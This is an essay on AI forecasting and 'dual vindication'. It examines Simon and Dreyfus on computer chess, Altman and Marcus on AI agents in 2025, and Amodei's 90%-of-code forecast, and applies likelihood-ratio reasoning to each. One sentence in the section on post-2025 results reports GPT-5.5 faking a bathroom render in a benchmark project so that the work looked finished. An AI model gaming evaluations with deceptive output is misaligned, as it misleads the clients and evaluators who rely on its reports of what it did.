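# Vague AI predictions and how opposing sides each claim to have been right

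## What makes a prediction checkable, and how a vague one lets both sides win

Since the 1950s, researchers, company heads, investors and critics have predicted what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, by when, and with what effect on the world. Firms and governments base their plans partly on these predictions. Many of the predictions use words such as "general", "agent" or "fast" without defining what would count. People who expected a great deal from AI and people who expected little can later look at the same events and both conclude that they were right.

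This outcome, in which two opposed camps each claim that the same event or period proved them right, is called dual vindication. A resolvable prediction prevents it, or at least exposes it, because people can settle whether the prediction was true at a stated time, by a stated rule that both sides would apply alike. The prediction's resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it counts as having come true or not. An old dispute about computer chess, now over, shows how much these criteria matter.

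### A chess champion within ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a talk to operations researchers about his work with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his survey of what computers could already do. One designed small electric motors, one played a fair game of checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess. On that basis he made four forecasts for the next ten years: a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition"; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

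Eight years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared these forecasts with the record in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The chess program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. No program could yet play "even amateur chess", and the deadline was two years off. Dreyfus attributed this to a limit of digital computers, not to slow engineering. He argued that a good player first notices where something interesting is happening and only then calculates, while a digital computer can only calculate, and the number of lines to calculate in chess grows exponentially.

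Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then arranged a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost the game, which *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* dates to 1967. Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that a computing newsletter printed the game with no comment except Dreyfus's own phrase about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

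By November 1967, no computer was close to winning the world chess title. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a book first published in 1972, observed that the ten years were "well up" and rated the best program as a class C amateur, roughly a modest club player. He also collected AI researchers' defences. Papert had called Simon's forecast a reasonable statement of what people in the field considered a possible goal for the near future. That reading turns the forecast into an aspiration, which a missed deadline cannot prove wrong. Donald Michie, a leading British researcher, had written in 1968 that machines already played at championship level. Dreyfus collected these defences as a hostile critic, but no chess result from those years supports Michie's claim.

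IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in New York between 3 and 11 May 1997, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Simon had allowed ten years, and the win came twenty-nine and a half years after that deadline, so his chess forecast was false as worded. The following year a computer scientist wrote to ask him for the source of the forecast. In the exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon supplied it and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again. He could count the chess forecast as a success only by ignoring the date, though the email is short and he may have had the general direction of research in mind.

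The other side had an answer too. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) described a rush to assure the public that the machine was not actually intelligent and that its win had no bearing on the future of AI. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* describes how tempted commentators were to insist that brute-force search had nothing in common with the way Kasparov found his moves. The argument was still going when a debate between Dennett and Dreyfus (2005), *Did Deep Blue's Win over Kasparov Prove That Artificial Intelligence Has Succeeded?*, appeared in print. McDermott himself had told his students a year before the match that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. "Many years" is vague enough that he could have defended the prediction, but he wrote that events had proved him wrong.

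### Had Dreyfus predicted anything?

Dreyfus had a point about the sentence the newsletter quoted, since it is in the present tense and he believed it was true in 1965. But Papert noticed that "no program can" is ambiguous. It may mean that no existing program does it, or that no program possibly could. Both readings are ordinary English, but the rest of the 1965 paper suggests the second, stronger one.

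Dreyfus did make a prediction elsewhere in the paper. He sorted intelligent activity into four areas and placed chess in one he called "complex-formal", along with go and the harder parts of mathematics. He wrote in his summary that significant developments in that area and in everyday, unstructured activity would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, of which the only prototype was the human brain. The prediction has no date and hardly needs one, since an ordinary digital computer could have refuted it on any day from 1965 onwards, but it does need a measure of what counts as "significant".

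Papert asked whether Dreyfus considered Mac Hack, Greenblatt's chess program, a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it merely played creditable tournament chess and had not won the world championship, he could not accuse researchers of self-delusion, since many of them hoped only for ordinary human competence. If he said yes and admitted he had been wrong about chess, nobody could tell where to trust his method, since he had used the same one for translation and pattern recognition. Papert was not neutral, and his memo is an angry draft from the institution where Greenblatt wrote the program, but the dilemma holds regardless of who raises it.

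Deep Blue ruled out the first answer, at least for chess. Anyone in 1965 would have counted a digital computer beating the best player alive as a significant development in computer chess. But Dreyfus had qualified his claims. He granted that his objection was only a practical one for a finite game, because a machine could in principle work through every line of play, and that only experiment would show how far faster machines could get. He also wrote that there would always be games that people can win and machines cannot. Even that claim still held in 1997 if "games" meant single games, because Kasparov won the first game of the match he lost.

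It is probably fairest to say that Simon's chess forecast was wrong about the date and Dreyfus's was wrong about the kind of machine. Neither forecast was right as written, but each man (or his supporters) could count the other's error as evidence that he had been right. This is a common way for both sides to end up claiming vindication.

By 1992 the target of Dreyfus's criticism had also changed. In the new introduction to his book, he wrote that his work since 1965 could be seen "in retrospect" as a repeatedly revised attempt to justify one intuition, that AI built from explicit facts and rules would eventually fail. He said this approach had failed, but granted that nobody had proved it impossible. He welcomed neural networks, programs that adjust many numerical connections in response to examples, as the better alternative. Yet researchers ran those networks on digital computers, and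 in 1965 he had said that the digital computer itself was the obstacle. The later claim is narrower and much easier to defend. A reader who saw only the 1992 version would think the 1965 paper was more precise than it was. Hindsight bias, people's tendency to remember having expected what happened, could explain the change without any bad faith.

### The parts of a resolvable prediction

A forecast must state six things in writing before it can fail in a way that everyone recognises. The table lists them alongside the two claims about chess.

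| Part | The question it answers | Simon and Newell on chess, 1957 | Dreyfus on chess-like tasks, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | What do the key words mean? | "Digital computer" and "chess champion", both fairly clear | "Significant developments", with no definition |
| Threshold | How much is enough? | The world championship | None |
| Date | By when? | Within ten years | None, but failure possible at any time |
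| Denominator | A share of what? | Not needed | Not needed |
| Probability | How sure is the forecaster? | None | None |
| Judge | Who decides, on what evidence? | Chess officials, by implication | None |

The chess forecast is relatively easy to check, mainly because chess already had officials and a championship title. Simon even allowed for a ban on computers, though he did not say how to judge the forecast if the ban held and a computer was plainly the strongest player. Deep Blue never held the title, since its match in New York was not a championship match. Someone reading the forecast literally could argue that it still has not come true. Almost nobody does, because Simon's intention is so clear, but relying on his intention rather than his wording takes judgment.

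Simon's three other forecasts had the same deadline and fared much worse as forecasts. One was that a computer would discover an "important new" theorem. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, praised a geometry program for discovering a new proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus treated this as an inflated claim of progress towards Simon's forecast, and pointed out that the theorem is elementary and that the proof goes back to Pappus, around the year 300. Papert answered that Ashby had never called the theorem important, only the proof ingenious. He added that the proof came from rules that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed in 1956 and that people had worked through by hand before any program existed. Dreyfus and Papert were arguing over what counted as "important" and "new", which nobody had defined.

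Simon's forecast about music did not specify who would decide whether it had come true. In the same talk, he had mentioned ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina, and had reported that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting. On a generous reading, this third forecast had nearly come true before he made it, but if a majority of leading critics had to agree, it might have stayed unresolved for generations.

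The phrase "most theories in psychology" does not specify which theories to count. They could be the theories that psychologists published in 1967, those in the textbooks, or all theories anyone had ever put forward, and each choice would give a quite different share. Including "qualitative statements" makes the prediction looser still, since much talk about the mind as a processor of information would qualify.

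None of the four predictions included a probability. A forecaster who is 95% sure and one who is 55% sure may write the same sentence, but a miss should damage the first forecaster's credibility far more. Without a stated probability, admirers can say afterwards that the forecaster was only thinking aloud, and critics can say he was certain.

### Vague, ambiguous and underspecified claims

Forecasts go wrong on paper in several ways, and the remedies differ.

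A vague claim, such as "AI will greatly speed up scientific research by 2030," has no sharp boundary between the cases that count and the cases that don't. If the typical project took 10% less time, hardly anyone would call that a great speed-up, and if it took 90% less, everyone would. For a wide range of results in between, competent people who agree on every measurement would still disagree about whether the forecast came true. A forecast can avoid this by giving a number, such as how much less time the typical project will take.

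An ambiguous claim has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. One example is "By the end of 2028 the best open AI model will match the best closed one." Some people call a model open if anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces, while others also require the developer to publish the training data and the code. A model might easily meet only the first condition. Adding a number doesn't remove the ambiguity, so the forecaster has to pick a meaning. Papert's pun on "can" is also ambiguous in this way.

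A claim is underspecified when its words are clear but its criteria don't cover a case that then occurs. Suppose someone forecasts that an AI system will outscore the median human entrant in next year's national mathematics contest, but doesn't say how to judge the forecast if the organisers cancel the contest, if a company runs its system on the questions a week after their publication, or if the system succeeds on one attempt in five. Nobody can foresee every such case, so careful forecasters also name a person or body to rule on any that their criteria miss.

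A forecast can also be clearly worded and still be about the wrong thing, and tightening the wording may even cause this. People rarely care about a test result except as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they do care about. The looser the connection between the two, the easier it is to accept the result but deny that it matters. Simon introduced his forecasts by announcing that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create", and success at chess was to be a sign of thinking. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, but the argument about whether machines think went on much as before.

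A proxy may also measure effort instead of difficulty. When Dreyfus compared good checkers programs with bad chess programs, Papert complained that he never considered that the gap might reflect only the diligence or competence of the programmers. The same doubt applies to Simon's side, because a ten-year forecast about chess depended partly on whether anyone with enough talent and money would work on it.

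### What a success is worth as evidence

How much a successful forecast should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the success would have been if the forecaster's view of the world were wrong. The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the probability of an observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the rival view is true. To update, multiply the odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

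Suppose someone who thinks AI progress is fast predicts that AI systems will become "really useful" in engineering within two years, and defines that in advance as a given score on a given set of tasks. With invented numbers, the chance that AI systems reach that score in time is 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. If they reach it, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. A reader who began at even odds between fast and slow now has odds of 3.5 to 1 that progress is fast, a probability of 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%.

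If the forecaster instead chooses what the prediction meant after seeing the events, success is easier to claim, because there is nearly always some task at which the systems have become really useful. Suppose the forecaster then declares success with probability 0.95 if progress is fast and 0.85 if it is slow. The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.85, about 1.12, and a reader who began at even odds ends up about 53% confident that progress is fast. The forecaster announces success more often than before, but each announcement provides almost no evidence. Readers who treat this kind of success like the first kind are misled, because they move to 78% on evidence that supports 53%.

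The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio also measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. A success under the fixed reading provides about 1.8 bits, compared with about 0.16 under the reading chosen afterwards.

A failure, by contrast, is about equally strong evidence under either reading. Under the fixed reading, it has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.8 and moves the reader from even odds to 27%. Under the flexible reading, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.15, which moves the reader to 25%. An admission of failure from someone who could easily have explained it away is therefore good evidence, but rare.

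A sceptic who predicted that progress would disappoint could be just as flexible, declaring success with probability 0.85 if progress is fast and 0.95 if it is slow. In either case, the two people's chances of declaring success add up to 1.8, so both will declare it at least 80% of the time. The fact that both claim success is therefore almost no evidence about the pace of progress.

The philosopher Karl Popper had made the general point in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). A statement is informative because it rules out possibilities, and the more it rules out, the more informative it is. The forecast that it will rain or not rain tomorrow is certain to be true but uninformative, because it rules out nothing. Simon's chess forecast ruled out reaching November 1967 without a computer champion, unless the rules barred computers from competing. This made it informative but also likely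 to be false, and Popper insisted that the two go together.

A 70% forecast rules out neither outcome, so no single event refutes it. Probability forecasts have to be tested many at a time, using scoring rules, which are formulas that rate a forecast once the outcome is known.

Fixed criteria settle whether an event happened, but not how probable it was under each view, and the two sides may honestly differ about that. Someone who thought in 1996 that enough raw search would beat Kasparov, whether or not machines were close to thinking, should have given Deep Blue's win about the same probability on both views. For that person, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the match was no evidence about machine thinking. This reasoning isn't evasive, but it is convincing only from someone who wrote it down before May 1997, because an observer can't distinguish anyone else who held it then from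 people who adopted it after the match.

### When both sides really are right

Two people can also legitimately both be right when their claims are compatible. "No program plays amateur chess today" and "a program will play good amateur chess within three years" might both have been true in 1965. A computer might also one day beat the world champion even if explicit facts and rules never produce general intelligence. Simon and Dreyfus held views close to these two in the 1990s. Events can't settle a dispute between people who hold such views, because they don't disagree on these points.

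A reader can test whether two predictions conflict by writing out both with their conditions and looking for a possible outcome that would make one true and the other false. If there is none, the predictions are compatible. If there is one, they conflict over that outcome, and the next step is to check whether it occurred. Two sides both claiming to have been right is a problem only when their predictions conflict over the event they both cite. Often the test can't be done because one of the predictions has no stated conditions.

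*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides participants in the wider debate into "transformationalists", or believers, who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", a more mixed group who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has strong and weak variants. A strong transformationalist regards the change as inevitable. A weak one, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, regards it as likely if present trends continue and superintelligence turns out to be technically feasible. Believers also disagree openly about when and how general intelligence will arrive, and whether it will be good or bad.

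Fisher and Severini argue that the quarrel is mainly philosophical, and that people disagree more about how to see the history of technology than about the machines. If they are right, no single result would have ended it. But that doesn't seem like a good enough reason to give up on checkable forecasts. Simon and Dreyfus disagreed about the nature of the mind, but "within ten years" could still be checked in November 1967, and the result didn't depend on either man's philosophy.

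Broad camps can easily make claims like "the sceptics were right", which don't specify which sceptics, or out of how many. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a camp has twenty members who make independent forecasts, each with a 10% chance of fitting what happens. The chance that at least one of them fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so in most years such a camp could quote a member whose forecast was right.

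## The prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Around New Year 2025, Sam Altman and Gary Marcus published seemingly opposite forecasts about AI agents. An agent, loosely defined, is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, for example by opening files, running programs and browsing the web. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, thought agents might start doing companies' work that year. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, thought they would attract hype and work badly. By early 2026, people on both sides believed that events had confirmed their view.

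### Altman's sentence, word by word

In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025, and that they may also "materially change the output of companies". The year is easy to check, but it is harder to establish whether agents have joined the workforce or materially changed companies' output.

Taken literally, a forecast that something "may" happen rules out nothing, but few people read it that way. VentureBeat's *OpenAI begins 2025 with massive hype for AGI, superintelligence* (2025) quoted Altman's sentence correctly, but under a subheading in which agents "will" join the workforce that year. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) made the same change. Altman's tone probably encouraged it, since in the previous sentence he said he was "now confident" that OpenAI knew how to build artificial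 general intelligence (AGI) as the company had traditionally understood it. Two versions of the forecast were therefore circulating almost at once, and only the "will" version, which Altman hadn't written, could prove false.

The word "first" makes the prediction easy to meet, since on a strict reading one working agent at each of two companies would be enough. But the same word would make the prediction wrong if a company had already put an agent to work in 2024, because the agents of 2025 wouldn't be the first.

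Altman came closest to defining "agents" a month later, in a post called *Three Observations*. He asked readers to imagine a software engineering agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could do, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and would be surprisingly bad at some things. But because he wrote "eventually", he was describing some later product. In the same post he predicted that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024, so he could also have claimed to be right if agents had changed very little.

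Altman himself put "join the workforce" in quotation marks, presumably because software doesn't take a job the way a person does. The phrase could mean that a company pays for an agent, that its employees give the agent work every day, or that the agent fills a position a person would otherwise hold. Each is much rarer than the one before.

In accounting, a fact is "material" if it could change an investor's decision, but in ordinary speech "materially" means little more than "noticeably". "Output" could mean lines of code, finished products or revenue. "Change" could be for better or worse, so a large increase in bad code would qualify. "Companies" could mean two start-ups or most large firms. The strictest requirement may come from the word "and", since agents must both join the workforce and change what companies produce, but most of the later verdicts ignored this.

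### Marcus's forecast by the same standard

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus listed 25 predictions for 2025. One was that agents would be "endlessly hyped" all year but "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. He put it under the heading "high confidence", which gives some indication of probability, though not a number.

The part about hype was close to certain to come true and included no way to measure hype. "Far from reliable" has no threshold and no list of tasks. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten might be good enough to draft routine emails but useless for paying invoices. The exception for narrow uses is as vague as Altman's "may". Coding might count as narrow because it is one occupation, but it is also a huge industry and the one where agents were most useful. If coding is narrow, agents could have transformed the software business without making the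 forecast wrong.

*AI agents hype versus reality redux* gives some idea of what Marcus would accept. He argued that reliable agents need a solution to hallucination (the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently), along with common sense, sound reasoning and enough understanding of people to infer what they want. His forecast was very safe by that demanding standard.

Marcus made more exact predictions in the same list. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in a bet he had just made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5%. The workforce threshold was generous, since, as a reader of his newsletter pointed out, losing 5 to 10% of jobs in a single year would still be massive. Another reader rewrote some of the list, for fun, as the forecasts of an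 AI enthusiast, changing "no more than four tasks" to "up to four" and describing endless hype as a popular topic.

Both forecasts could be true. Suppose some software companies ship much more because of coding agents, but the agents still make frequent mistakes and engineers check everything they do. Altman's forecast would then be true, and so would Marcus's, provided that coding counts as a narrow use or that agents in need of checking count as unreliable. If no company had used agents at all, Marcus would have been right, and Altman would not have been strictly wrong because he said "may". The only outcome that would have clearly refuted either forecast was widespread, dependable agents, which would have proved Marcus wrong.

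### How people judged the year

In June 2025, Altman wrote in a post called *The Gentle Singularity* that 2025 had seen "the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that writing code would never be the same. This claim is about what agents can do. He didn't mention the output of companies, which had been half of the January forecast.

In October, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, gave an interview that both camps could cite. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that he spoke of the "decade of agents" in response to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He found the existing agents "extremely impressive" and used them daily. But by an agent he meant something like an employee or an intern, and as replacements for one "they just don't work". They lacked intelligence, couldn't operate a computer well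 enough, and didn't remember what people told them. He estimated that fixing these problems would take about ten years, based on his intuition and some 15 years of seeing how other people's predictions turned out.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before he heard the interview with Karpathy. Willison (2025) attributed their apparent disagreement to different definitions of an agent, since they agreed about most of the facts. He wrote that agents that could replace people and learn on the job were definitely not arriving in 2025, but that coding agents that were really good at running tools in a loop already existed. Karpathy rated coding agents highly for routine code but had found them unhelpful on nanochat, an unusual project of his own.

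Others gave a later date. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that 2026 might be the proper year of the agent, when people would start getting a lot of value from agents on a variety of tasks, and that the impact would grow in 2027 and again in 2028. A decade seemed like an eternity to him.

In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the question as settled. He quoted Altman's sentence, including its "may", and still called it "a bold prediction". He also cited a firmer statement by Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Weil's statement is easier to check because it gives examples and has no "may". But it is about ChatGPT, and showing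 that ChatGPT disappointed doesn't settle whether coding agents changed what software companies produced.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that despite the hype agents "didn't turn out to be reliable", and that by his own count 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions had proved correct. He may well be right about most of them, but the score is less impressive than it looks. Four of the predictions were that generative AI would stay unreliable, keep hallucinating and keep making reasoning errors, and that agents would be unreliable. If one of these came true, the other three very probably would too. Several others were that an existing state of affairs would continue.

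### Whether agents could do the work

The best evidence for sceptics about agents' capability came from the Remote Labor Index, a test that Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released in October 2025. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, in fields such as architecture, video, audio, design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three experts vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Scale AI reports that the experts agreed 94.4% of the time.

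At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent succeeded on 1.25%, or about three. Much of the failed work looked amateurish or was incomplete, and some files were corrupt or empty. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

These results are hard to reconcile with any claim that agents joined the workforce as independent freelancers in 2025. They provide much less evidence about agents that work under supervision, which is what Altman had described in February. An agent that does 80% of a project well and leaves the rest to a person scores nothing on that project. The test also leaves out work that involves talking to clients. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score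 wouldn't imply that AI could take over whole professions.

### Adoption, speed and output

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives more direct evidence about output. METR had 16 developers work through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The sample was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and the tools dated from the first half of 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. Still, the result is a strong reason not to count testimony about productivity as evidence, and believers relied on a good deal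 of it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the measured gains are too small. METR thought developers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but could not say how much. A sceptic who still cites the first trial's 19% slowdown is citing a sound result about tools that developers have since replaced.

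*The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. If joining the workforce means being adopted by companies, agents had done so at over a quarter of large firms in 2025, provided the firms' reports are reliable and they mean roughly the same thing by "scaling". But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings was flat at 37%. Marcus's side can cite that figure against the claim about output, though it counts firms with any effect, however small, so it would stay flat even if the effect doubled at every firm that already had one.

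Research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang shows why "output" needs a definition. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The change is huge if output means code, as in the separate forecast that AI would write 90% of it. It is moderate if output means releases, though most managers would probably still call it material, and there is hardly any change if output means downloads. Because 180% is a maximum, the typical gap between activity and releases may be smaller.

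### Both forecasts as resolvable ones

The table lists three rewritten versions of Altman's forecast and two of Marcus's. The Remote Labor Index didn't exist in January 2025, so a forecaster then would have had to describe such a test and name someone to run it.

| Forecast and reading | Resolvable wording for 2025 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, adoption | At least 25% of firms with revenue above $1 billion tell McKinsey they are scaling agents | 27% | True |
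| Altman, capability | An agent released by 31 December completes at least 10% of Remote Labor Index projects | Best score for a 2025 model: 3.75% | False |
| Altman, output | The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings rises by five points by McKinsey's next survey | Flat at 37% | False |
| Marcus, remote work in general | No agent released by 31 December completes half of Remote Labor Index projects | Best score for a 2025 model: 3.75% | True |
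| Marcus, coding included | Experienced developers are no faster with AI tools than without them | METR: slower in early 2025, probably faster later, with wide uncertainty | Unclear |

Altman's original sentence requires both adoption and an effect on output, so it resolves as false under these criteria. That verdict depends on criteria chosen after the event, a practice forecasters should avoid. With a threshold of 30% instead of 25%, the adoption forecast would have failed too, and if "output" had meant software releases, his prediction might have resolved as true. Marcus does better, mainly because his forecast was so easy to meet. Speed is also only a proxy for reliability, and he could reasonably object to having his coding forecast judged by it.

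A fairer test would have been for both men to give a probability for the same event, such as an agent released in 2025 completing 10% of the projects. Suppose Altman had said 60% and Marcus 5%. No agent completed that many, so the result would have favoured Marcus's view by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. But Altman said "may", and nobody can tell whether he meant something closer to 60% or to 20%. At 20%, the ratio would have been 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, which would have given readers almost no reason to believe one man over the other.

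### What has changed since 2025

Agents have improved a good deal at freelance work. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects (about 38), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Some of the rise from 2.5% came from changes to the agents' set-up, though companies that use agents can improve their set-ups too. The budget for each project had risen from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent now worked with a second one that criticised its drafts.

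The results still depend heavily on who judges the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human ones, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9%, nearly three times its score from the human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

People can now bet on this number under written rules. The Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* resolves to the highest rate that Scale AI or the Center for AI Safety officially reports by 31 December 2026. The rules also cover what happens if a new version of the test replaces the old one. At one point traders considered a score between 20% and 30% most likely, but gave it only a 24% probability.

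There is also more evidence about jobs, but it is harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. Companies may have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the count reflects their stated reasons more than the effect of agents. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and data on what clients ask for doesn't show whether agents can replace the freelancers.

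The research organisation Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt, AI had failed every task that one of its researchers tried to hand over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, now scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both, and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A believer in the prediction can cite the first result and a sceptic the second without necessarily disagreeing, because the 65% includes credit for partly finished work, while the employee standard is a pass mark.

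## The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. This forecast had a number and a deadline, whereas Altman's sentence about agents had only a year. Around the end of those six months, several news outlets declared the forecast a failure, while Amodei said it had come true. They could disagree because he had never specified which code the 90% referred to.

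### What Amodei said

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at a public Council on Foreign Relations event, when asked how AI would affect jobs. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that after twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

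The first claim is a testable forecast, which is wrong if AI's share is still below 90% on 10 September 2025. The second, like Altman's sentence, is worded with "may", so no outcome could prove it wrong. Amodei also said that programmers would still have to decide what a piece of software should do, design it and judge whether it was secure. He expected them to become more productive as long as such tasks remained, though he thought AI would eventually do those tasks too.

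Some reports lost these distinctions. Three days later, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption stated that Amodei had predicted AI would write all code within a year. Six months after the prediction, a press article reposted on a forum as *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* shortened the timeline for AI writing "essentially all" code from twelve months to three.

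It isn't clear whose code Amodei meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. But he was answering a question about jobs in general and said "the code" without qualification, so "all code" is probably the more natural reading. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, seems to have understood it that way. Fore reports that Krishna disagreed within days and expected the share to be "more like 20-30%". Krishna's number has the same defect as Amodei's, and Fore gives no date for it.

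### The verdicts at six months

In early September 2025, The Information's column *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* took the forecast to be about "all code" and said that over six months had passed, although the deadline was still a few days away. Its two reporters asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, even when it goes against the chatbot's maker. The founder of an AI start-up told the reporters he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote 90% of the code for the parts of a website that users see, but said the share was much lower for the systems behind them.

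ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also judged the forecast to have failed, though it acknowledged that AI's share of code across whole industries was hard to measure. It relied on large companies' own statements. Google had put its share of AI-generated code at more than 25% in late 2024, and Microsoft's chief executive had said "maybe 20%, 30%" in April 2025. Both figures were months old, and Google's predated the forecast. Still, the worldwide share would have had to rise very fast to reach 90% by September, and nobody produced evidence that it had.

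Amodei defended his forecast the same month, saying that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic and that people thought the forecast was wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right that he hadn't predicted mass layoffs within six months. But The Information and ITPro had judged the forecast by the share of code, so he was answering an easier objection than the one they had made. His range is also very wide, since people write three times as much of the code at 70% as at 90%.

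In October, Amodei went further on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. He said that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. His wording suggests that he had not originally meant only Anthropic's code. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90% of all code at Anthropic, and Amodei answered "on many teams", adding "not uniformly".

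Most readers of the coverage would have missed that correction. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and several partner companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams".

### Greenblatt's check

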